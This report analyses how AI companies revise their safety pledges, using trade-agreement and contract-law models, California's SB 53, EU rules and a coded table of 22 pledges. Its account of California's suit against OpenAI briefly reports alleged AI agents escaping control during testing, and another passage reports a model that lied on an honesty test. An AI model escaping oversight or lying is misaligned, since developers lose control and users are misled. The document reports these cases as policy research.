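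An earlier paper by Lohmann, *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treats the penalty for overriding a rule as something to design. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does, and it can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. When an extreme shock makes dismissal worthwhile, the banker gives way to avoid it. This arrangement doesn't require the rule to hold in every case, so it counts against a very strict reading of the first premise, on which a commitment must hold no matter what. It also suggests that Habryka was consistent in approving of the change and still wanting Anthropic to face a penalty for it, since a company will describe every change as justified if justified changes carry no penalty.

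### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements usually include an escape clause that lets a country raise barriers temporarily when an industry is in trouble. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models when such a clause helps. In the model, political pressure varies unpredictably each year and determines how much a government would gain by breaking the agreement (B). A government that uses the escape clause incurs a penalty (k). If the penalty were above a maximum (K), the government would rather leave the agreement for good than accept it.

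| Size of the penalty | When B is smaller than k | When B is larger than k |
|---|---|---|
| k is zero or very small | Rarely happens | The government uses the clause almost every year |
| k is moderate, at most K | The government keeps the agreement | It pays, breaks the rule for a year and returns |
| k is above K | The government keeps the agreement | It leaves for good if the pressure is severe enough |

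When two countries are uncertain about the future, they can write an agreement with an escape clause that is at least as good for both as the same agreement without one. If using the clause carries a suitable penalty, cooperation lasts longer, because a government under pressure can bend the agreement instead of abandoning it. The history of world trade rules broadly fits this account. Countries that used the general escape clause owed their partners compensation or faced retaliation, and they invoked it only 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used the rules against "dumping" (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which had lighter consequences for the user, more than two thousand times from 1970 on. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of rules deal with different complaints.

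These results support Karnofsky's view that a promise with an exit can be better than a rigid one. They also support the sceptic in the case that matters most here, a policy that its author can amend without consequence. Such a policy is like an agreement whose escape clause carries no penalty, and Rosendorff and Milner expect governments to use such a clause all the time.

A company's pledge is also weaker than a trade agreement in two ways. A government accepts the penalty because its partner would otherwise stop cooperating, but a company that makes a promise on its own has no such partner. The trade rule also applies again the next year, whereas an amended pledge stays amended. Karnofsky considered keeping the old RSP until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause. He decided against this partly because he expected invoking it would alarm nobody, which in the model means that k is close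 to zero.

A high penalty for going back on a promise can also discourage strong promises. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify this penalty as a key reason policymakers avoid them. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first RSP if he had known how people would treat later changes. People who punish every retreat should therefore expect smaller promises, though companies will probably be more likely to keep them.

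### Illusory promises in contract law

Contract law has a doctrine close to the sceptic's argument. A promise to sell a car "if I feel like it" is illusory and cannot support a binding contract, because it leaves the seller entirely free. This supports the claim that a pledge its author can freely amend is not a commitment, at least when the author's freedom is complete. But courts often find a real promise even when the limit on that freedom is quite small, such as a duty to give notice before ending the agreement.

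The doctrine is about what a court will enforce, but a promise can influence the person who made it even if no court would enforce it. Rosendorff and Milner compare the escape clauses they study with a different legal idea, efficient breach, which holds that the law should let people break a contract when that is more efficient than performing it. Efficient breach works only if someone can set the damages and make the party that broke the contract pay them. Nobody has that power over a company that edits its own safety policy.

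The sceptic therefore seems right about Anthropic's promise to pause but wrong about the policy as a whole. The old RSP bound Anthropic only as long as keeping a promise would hurt the company less than breaking it. Building better filters took a lot of work, but publicly failing to build them would have hurt Anthropic more. A pause lasting years would have hurt it far more than the criticism it received for dropping the promise.

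### Three invented pledges

The amendment procedure changes that cost, as an invented example shows. A company called Alder promises not to release a model until its filters pass a published test. When a new model's filters fail, each day of delay costs Alder $1 million, while amending the pledge would cost it $20 million in lost goodwill. Alder never breaches a rule in force, but it amends the rule whenever that is cheaper than waiting.

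| Time needed to fix the filters | Alder can amend at will | Alder must give 90 days' notice and reasons | Alder needs an outsider's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Waits 10 days | Waits 10 days | Waits 10 days |
| 60 days | Amends and releases at once | Waits 60 days | Waits 60 days, unless the outsider agrees to a change |
| 300 days | Amends and releases at once | Gives notice and releases after 90 days | Waits 300 days, unless the outsider agrees to a change |

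Alder would keep even a pledge it can amend at will if doing so meant a delay of no more than 20 days. A 90-day notice period raises that limit to 110 days, because Alder would have to wait out the notice and then still lose $20 million in goodwill. If Alder had to give reasons for the change, good ones might reduce that loss and poor ones might increase it, provided that the audience could tell them apart.

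Alder could get around the notice period by giving notice before it needs the change, but outsiders would then have three months to ask why. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to announce its insider amendment by 21 February 2025 to have it in force when it activated ASL-3 on 22 May. The amendment took effect eight days before the activation.

Requiring an outsider's consent to changes protects the pledge longest, but only if the outsider is independent and understands the evidence. If Alder can replace an outsider who refuses, it can again amend the pledge almost at will. A very strict outsider could also drive Alder to break the pledge openly in the 300-day case, much as too high a penalty drives governments out of a trade agreement. A company that foresaw this might never make the pledge.

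Both procedures also have to apply to changes to the procedures themselves. Otherwise, Alder could delete the notice requirement without notice and amend the pledge the same day.

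## Rules and laws on how a pledge may be changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not promised advance notice of changes to their safety frameworks, and none of them needs an outsider's consent to make them. Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to explain certain changes, and California can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to satisfy these laws, so some of their best-known promises fall outside the strictest legal duties.

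### Amendment procedures

OpenAI has two frameworks, each with its own procedure for changes. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal obligations. The table compares both with Anthropic's policy, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework and an ordinary usage policy. "In practice" marks things a company does without having promised them.

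| | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, framework of February 2025 | OpenAI, usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group, executives or any of five named officers | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who approves | Board | Chief executive or delegate | Not specified; the legal department oversees the process | Not specified | The company |
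| Independent body | Long-Term Benefit Trust, consulted only | None | None; a board committee and an Irish subsidiary's board see material updates | None | None |
| Notice before effect | None; publishes by the effective date | None | None; publishes within 30 days afterwards | None | None required; 30 days in practice for the latest version |
| Reasons | In practice | In practice, in 2025 | Required for material updates | Not required | Brief, in practice |
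| Old versions kept | In practice | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised |
| Changes marked | Log required; marked-up copies of several versions in practice | List of changes in 2025, in practice | Log of material updates required | Not required | Log, in practice |

OpenAI's legal document has a better rule on giving reasons for changes than the Preparedness Framework, although the Framework contains the company's more ambitious promises. The legal document is vague about approval. It has OpenAI present material updates to the two boards "for oversight", which doesn't clearly give either board a veto.

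Anthropic promises to keep past versions of its Roadmap available, but for the RSP it promises only to keep the current version online and to log the differences. Its archive of Roadmap goals lists each completed goal with its original wording and target date, so readers can check whether the company lowered the standard after setting it.

Anthropic also has a rule for changes in its practices, which can weaken protection even if the policy stays the same. After describing a safeguard in a Risk Report, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy departures from it, generally in the next report. Reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders may learn of a weaker safeguard months after the change. Anthropic says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

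### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Of the parties involved in these procedures, the Trust comes closest to being an independent outsider. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. In July it announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined them.

Anthropic's board may change the RSP even if the Trust objects. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the Trust's advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees supported or opposed removing the pause.

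Version 3.2 of the RSP, in April 2026, gave the Trust more say over how Anthropic applies the policy. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers. The policy also formally requires Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. These powers rest on the RSP itself, and the Trust cannot stop the board from deleting them.

The Trust's stronger power comes from Anthropic's corporate structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, so a board that weakened the RSP against the Trust's advice would risk replacement. That threat is less credible for small changes, since dismissing directors over a minor amendment would be drastic.

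A company the founders control holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, though not on the directors the Trust elects. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than one for AI safety. He also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If they can, even a formal Trust veto over the RSP would protect the policy less than the word "independent" suggests.

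### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Mayer Brown, 2025).

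Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The company still decides most of what it promises, but the duty to comply now makes it unlawful to break a promise while it is in force. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

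Under SB 53, a covered company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to explain their changes, but SB 53 makes the explanation a legal duty.

This duty has several gaps:

- The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. A company could treat a change like Anthropic's insider amendment as a minor clarification and publish no justification.
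- The 30 days run after the change. A company that changed its framework on 1 March could publish the new text as late as 31 March, and the section does not settle which version it must comply with in between.
- Nobody has to accept the justification. "Our rivals have not adopted similar safeguards" would do, provided that it was not false or misleading.

SB 53 therefore constrains breaches much more than amendments, since a company can still avoid a breach, and the fine, by amending its pledge first. The fine for a breach is also small compared with the money at stake. In the invented example, each day of delay cost Alder $1 million, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal the cost of one day's delay.

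The framework must also describe how the company revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. This less conspicuous requirement could be more useful, because the company must comply with its framework, which makes any amendment procedure in it enforceable. If Alder put its 90 days' notice into its California framework and then skipped the notice, it would break the law. SB 53 does not require any notice period, so a company would have to include one voluntarily.

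The same section bars every frontier developer from making false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans apply only to material statements and exempt those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

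Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, which could let an investigator later compare it with the published version.

### New York, the European Union and the Federal Trade Commission

The other main laws differ more in their penalties and enforcers than in what they require of a company that changes its framework.

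| Law | Dates | Duty when a framework changes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
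| EU, AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 | Log how and why the text changed; give regulators the new text within five business days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United States, FTC Act | In force for decades | No specific duty, but a ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Usually no fine for a first violation; more than $50,000 per violation of a later order |

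New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It will help people who rely on a pledge mainly by allowing a second state to act if a company's statements are false.

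The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories must assess their safety framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. Fines are for violating the Act, so a company that departs from the Code is not automatically fined. But the fines can be far larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined 3% of it, or €600 million.

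European regulators also see more than the public does. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of the framework it keeps for the EU. Regulators can compare successive versions of the full text, but the public can compare only the summaries, so OpenAI could remove a promise from the full text without the public seeing any change.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has no rule specific to AI frameworks, but it has long objected to certain changes of terms. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised not to share its customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The FTC called this retroactive change unfair. In February 2024 FTC staff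 applied the principle to AI in a blog post, warning companies that quietly rewriting their terms to use customers' data for training could be unfair or deceptive.

The principle fits promises about data much better than safety pledges. Gateway's customers had already given it their data in return for the promise, and the company kept the data while withdrawing the promise. When OpenAI quietly deleted its military ban in January 2024, it took nothing from existing customers and gave them more freedom. Dropping a promise to pause is similar, because it affects models the company has not yet released.

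A business that signed a long contract because of a published safeguard and then lost the safeguard would be a closer fit. It would still have to show that the promise mattered to its decision, and a phrase such as "may be updated by Anthropic" would weaken its case.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic called the policy a "voluntary framework" and wrote that it would address legal requirements that exceed or differ from it in separate documents. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. It described the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while its new document focuses on specific regulatory obligations.

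Both companies give practical reasons for keeping separate documents. Anthropic wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures, and it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean such things as existential threats. The laws use a lower threshold, which OpenAI summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI also wants a policy that does not depend on the laws' thresholds for computing power. A single document for every purpose would be long and full of conflicting definitions.

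Liability probably matters too, though neither company mentions it. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for breaking any promise in its legal framework, while a promise in a voluntary policy carries less of that risk. Separating the framework from the policy gives a company a reason to promise less in the framework, but without the separation it might not make the more ambitious promises anywhere.

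OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, defines its highest cybersecurity tier, Tier 3, in nearly the same terms as "Critical" in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. But only the Preparedness Framework includes a promise to halt further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also says it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which suggests that it might otherwise stop, but it does not promise to.

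The legal document also omits OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards because of a rival. Anthropic's duties to delay development in certain competitive situations are in its RSP, so SB 53 does not require the company to follow them unless it repeats them in its compliance framework. The same was true of its promise to pause. Anthropic removed that promise 54 days after SB 53 took effect and published a justification, although California apparently did not require one.

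The legal texts sometimes cover more risks than the companies' own policies. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal document covers "harmful manipulation" because the EU Code requires signatories to consider it. This category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not yet defined any levels for it. Still, the company cannot remove the subject from its European obligations just by editing its own policy. Similarly, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the RSP in February 2026, but California's definition of catastrophic risk still includes them.

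A court may not fully accept this division. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. California could argue that the legal framework therefore incorporates part of the voluntary one. OpenAI would reply that it expressly named the legal one as its framework under SB 53, which seems the stronger argument about a promise as specific as the halt.

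California's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk covers voluntary policies as well as the framework the law requires. But it does not cover broken promises. A statement such as "We monitor all our agents" may be false on the day the company makes it. A promise such as "We will halt development" would be misleading if the company never meant it, which is hard to prove, but an honest promise does not become a false statement because the company later withdraws it.

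### The FTC inquiry and California's suit against OpenAI

The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models.

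In those reports the FTC was still gathering evidence, and its subpoenas are not accusations. It is unclear whether the agency is interested in changes to the companies' policies or only in whether their products and conduct matched what they told consumers.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that, in the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

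The state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little afterwards. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

The cover of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans fraudulent business practices and "unlawful" ones, which lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, along with restitution and any profits from the alleged practices. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, but a court could find many violations of the Unfair Competition Law if it counted each misleading statement separately.

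OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is less than three weeks old, and the allegations remain unproven.

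Four advocacy groups brought a broader case that month under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm from systems they do not fully understand. They are challenging the development of the models more than any particular pledge, so a company could lose even if it had kept every published promise.

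If OpenAI had openly lowered its testing standards before July, Bonta would have found it harder to call its assurances misleading, though he could still have argued that the testing was a public nuisance. Bonta is also asking for court orders forcing OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. OpenAI could rewrite either of its frameworks at any time, but it would need a court's permission to change an order.

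## Which wordings lasted

Court orders and AI safety laws are too recent to have determined whether most pledges lasted. Until 2026, a pledge was protected mainly by its wording, the company's good faith and scrutiny. Comparing how differently worded pledges fared therefore gives some idea of whether the wording mattered.

### The pledges and the coding rules

The table below codes 22 pledges. Fifteen are described above, but many of those are well known because something went wrong, so a list of them alone would exaggerate how often pledges fail. The other seven come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and prints old and new wordings side by side. They include a rule that Magic, a coding startup, has left unchanged. The table omits the White House and Seoul commitments because each would need a row for every signatory.

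The coding follows these rules:

- A pledge has a revision clause if its own document allows for change. It also has one if it belongs to a safety framework covered by the Seoul commitments, which allow every signatory's approach to evolve.
- A pledge is precise if it names a number, a date, or a particular act or customer, so that two informed readers would usually agree on whether the company had kept it.
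- "Outside hold" means that someone outside the company must consent to a change, or that a law or contract backs the pledge. "Law?" marks frameworks that changed after California's SB 53 took effect and may also be the company's legally required framework.
- Cost means what keeping the pledge would have demanded when it first weakened, or demands now if it is intact. A lost contract, a delayed model or a large share of the company's resources counts as high. "Later" means that a high cost lay ahead but had not yet arrived.
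- A pledge is weakened if the company has amended it to demand less or has clearly breached it. It is disputed if the company never withdrew it but people disagree about whether the company kept it.
- Months run from publication to the first weakening or dispute, or to 5 December 2026 for intact pledges. A plus sign means that the latest evidence is older than that.

| Pledge | Hedge | Precise | Outside hold | Cost | Fate | Months |
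|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: four kinds of AI it will not build, June 2018 | Revision | No | None | High | Weakened, February 2025 | 80 |
| OpenAI: no military use, by May 2023 | Revision | Yes | None | High | Weakened, January 2024 | 8–11 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready, September 2023 | Revision, competitor | No | None | Later | Weakened, October 2024; removed, February 2026 | 13 |
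| Anthropic: test every three months, September 2023 | Revision | Yes | None | Low | Weakened: missed once, then amended in October 2024 | 13 at most |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, September 2023 | Revision, deferred | Yes | None | Later | Weakened, March 2025 | 18 |
| Anthropic: protect models from sophisticated insiders, by October 2024 | Revision | No | None | Later | Weakened, May 2025 | 7–20 |
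| OpenAI: continue to enable outside research and government access, December 2023 | Revision | No | None | Low | Weakened, April 2025 | 16 |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company: test models quarterly, June 2024 | Revision, soft | Yes | None | Low | Weakened, July 2026 | 25 |
| Google DeepMind: danger threshold at about twice the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, February 2025 | Revision | Yes | None | Later | Weakened, September 2025 | 8 |
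| Meta: do not release "high" risk models, February 2025 | Revision | No | Law? | Unclear | Weakened, April 2026 | 14 |
| Microsoft: discuss improving its framework every six months, February 2025 | Revision | Yes | Law? | Low | Weakened, February 2026 | 12 |
| xAI: deploy only models that lie less than half the time on a set test, August 2025 | Revision | Yes | Law? | High | Weakened: exceeded within weeks, removed in June 2026 | Under 1 |
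| OpenAI: 20% of compute for Superalignment, July 2023 | Temporal | No | None | High | Disputed, May 2024 | 10 |
| OpenAI: halt development of Critical models, April 2025 | Revision, deferred | No | None | High | Disputed, August 2026 | 16 |
| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition, June 2020 | None | No | None | High | Disputed, 2023 | 31–42 |
| Amazon: no facial recognition for police, June 2020 | Temporal | Yes | None | Low | Intact | 43+ |
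| Microsoft: no facial recognition for US police, June 2020 | Temporal | Yes | None | Low | Intact | 47+ |
| Magic: a score of 50% on a coding test as a trigger, July 2024 | Revision | Yes | None | Unclear | Intact | 26+ |
| Anthropic: at least ASL-3 protections for certain models, February 2026 | Revision | No | None | Low | Intact | 9 |
| Anthropic: refuse the Department of War two uses, February 2026 | None | Yes | None | High | Intact | 9 |
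| Anthropic: find jailbreaks as well as the public does by January 2027 | Revision, soft | Yes | None | Low | Met, October 2026 | – |
| OpenAI and the Department of War: no intentional domestic surveillance, March 2026 | None | No | Consent and contract | Low | Intact | 9 |

Some of these codes are debatable. Anthropic's promise to pause survived in some form until February 2026, so it could be coded as lasting 29 months. But Zhu counts the October 2024 version as a weakening, because it allowed interim measures and said Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" where the first version said it would pause. Amazon's later terms describe its moratorium more narrowly than the 2020 announcement did, and a stricter coder would call that an amendment.

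### What the counts show

| Group | Pledges | Weakened | Disputed | Intact or met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision clause | 16 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| No revision clause | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Precise | 12 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Vague | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High cost | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| High cost still to come | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low cost | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Cost unclear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Companies weakened 12 of the 16 pledges that had revision clauses, half of those 12 within about 13 months. They have not clearly weakened any of the six pledges without a clause. If the 12 weakenings had been spread at random across all 22 pledges, the chance of none falling on those six would be about 0.3%.

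All 16 pledges with a revision clause come from standing documents, such as usage policies and safety frameworks, which companies rewrite from time to time. The six without one come from announcements, a public statement and a contract. A company that reopens a standing document tends to change many rules at once. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy into version 3.0 and found only nine that were neither stronger nor weaker. Companies don't issue new versions of announcements, so a company that moves away from one usually leaves it in place, and people argue about whether it still applies. This happened with IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition and OpenAI's compute pledge.

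The table therefore gives good reason to expect pledges in regularly revised documents to change, but little reason to think revision clauses cause the changes. Nearly all safety frameworks allow for revision, so there is no comparable group without the clause. Google's list had an unusually explicit revision clause and lasted longer than any other pledge in the table.

Precise pledges did not last longer than vague ones. Seven of the twelve precise pledges weakened, compared with five of the ten vague ones, and the precise pledges that weakened did so slightly sooner. The outcomes of precise pledges were clearer, since all three disputed pledges are vague, but the coding rule makes this partly true by definition.

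Companies may be more likely to delete numbers than other wording, because numbers leave them the least discretion. In August 2025, xAI promised to deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model made for coding. A later model lied 49% of the time, and in June 2026 xAI replaced the number with unspecified "risk acceptance criteria". Google DeepMind removed "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

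Four pledges required only what the company was already doing. OpenAI had promised to "continue" giving outside researchers and governments access, IBM had already stopped selling facial recognition, and Anthropic had ASL-3 protections in place and had never agreed to the two military uses. One of these pledges weakened, one is in dispute, and Anthropic's two are intact. This is slightly better than the rest of the table, but Anthropic's two are only nine months old, and most of the pledges that later weakened also lasted that long. A pledge to deliver something is safer once the company has delivered it. Anthropic has already built its system for finding jailbreaks, but it can still drop future goals from its Roadmap.

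Companies dropped at least four pledges before keeping them became burdensome: Anthropic's promises on pausing, ASL-4 and insiders, and DeepMind's threshold. By contrast, companies dropped the military bans after defence work had become attractive. These four cases alone would overstate the danger, since frameworks contain many other promises about future models that nobody has changed. Still, outsiders shouldn't take much comfort from a pledge that hasn't yet been burdensome to keep.

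Pledges that take little effort to keep can also be weakened. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve, explaining that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California and the European Union both require a yearly review, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to relax a stricter voluntary promise.

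### Other explanations for the pattern

Twelve of the 22 pledges come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and several of those changed in the same revision, so the table contains fewer independent cases than rows. It also provides almost no evidence about outside consent, because only OpenAI's contract required it, and that contract is nine months old.

The companies were also responding to the same events. Nine of the twelve weakenings came after the change of US administration in January 2025, four of them within about three months of each other in that spring. Competition in AI was intensifying and the Pentagon was offering large contracts. Pledges with very different wordings could all have fallen because keeping any of them had become harder. (The timing has a duller explanation as well, since many of the frameworks appeared between 2023 and early 2025 and were due for a revision.)

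Companies also have more reason to hedge a promise they expect to abandon than one they are sure they will keep. A hedge may therefore be a sign that a company will abandon a promise, without being the cause. In that case, outsiders could still treat the hedge as a warning, but forcing the company to delete it would not make the promise any stronger.

### Trackers of policy changes

Zhu's study is the most systematic of the larger efforts. It covers 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, traces individual commitments through twelve revisions, and records whether each became stronger, became weaker or stayed the same. Its counts add up to 536 commitments in the earlier versions, of which 230, or 43%, became weaker, moved to another document or disappeared. Of the commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker.

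The 75% figure depends somewhat on the counting rules. Zhu counted commitments that became both stronger and weaker as weakened; without those cases, the share is 70%. An AI model did much of the first coding, and no second person checked the results independently. Repeated runs by AI models agreed well on whether commitments had weakened, but less well on whether companies had properly announced the changes. Revisions also vary widely. Only 38% of the changes in DeepMind's latest revision weakened commitments, and Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments.

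Companies published explanations for eight revisions, but 64% of the material changes in those revisions were either left out of the explanation or mentioned only as part of a broad category. The explanations failed to clearly mention 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. SB 53 required xAI to publicly justify deleting the honesty threshold if its framework is the one California requires and the deletion was a "material modification".

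Five of the twelve developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had not issued a revised version of their frameworks by September 2026. Any study of texts would count their pledges as long-lived, but some of these companies may have left their frameworks unchanged because they paid little attention to them or didn't use them.

The best-known ongoing tracker is the Midas Project's Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It is useful for finding cases but can't show how often pledges fail, because it doesn't sample them systematically. Gallagher uses it to describe companies that change their rules, ignore them or evade them. Evasion is the hardest of these to detect by comparing versions of a policy, because the wording stays the same.

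Gallagher gives two examples from February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without all the safeguards against misalignment that critics thought its framework required. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said those safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance", then released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those of the older model, then said it had also run additional ones. A study that looked only at amendments would have counted both pledges as intact, so the true rate of failure is probably higher than such studies suggest.

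The Midas Project (2025) tracked deadlines too, checking the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments after the Paris summit. It found that most had not done everything they had promised.

Trackers of ordinary terms of service cover many more documents but started too late to show much about which wordings lasted. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* (2026) covers 9,467 provisions on 59 AI platforms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Governance* (2026) lists six significant changes since March 2026, two of them bad for consumers and four neutral.

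The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has experts grade whole companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers scored nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios notes that the reviewers largely share the institute's concerns, but Zhu's side-by-side texts support their finding on Anthropic and Meta. The four companies had worded their pledges differently, yet all retreated from what was potentially their most expensive promise, which suggests that cost mattered more than wording.

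Precise wording is hard to study because companies use so little of it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The precise pledges in the table mostly cover details, such as how often to run a test, while nearly all the central promises about acceptable risk are vague.

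### Sixteen companies and one set of promises

The White House commitments of 2023 come closer to an experiment, because many companies signed almost the same words. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken directly from the text. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had done what each indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

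| Group or company | Score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies, average | 53% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| The seven signatories of July 2023, average | 69% |
| The eight signatories of September 2023, average | 45% |

The wording can't explain a 70-point gap between companies that made the same promises. Part of the gap arose because Apple signed only in July 2024 and had less time to carry them out. The companies also differ in business and resources, and the promises fitted some of them badly. For instance, the promises to protect model weights made little sense for a company that mostly does not develop models.

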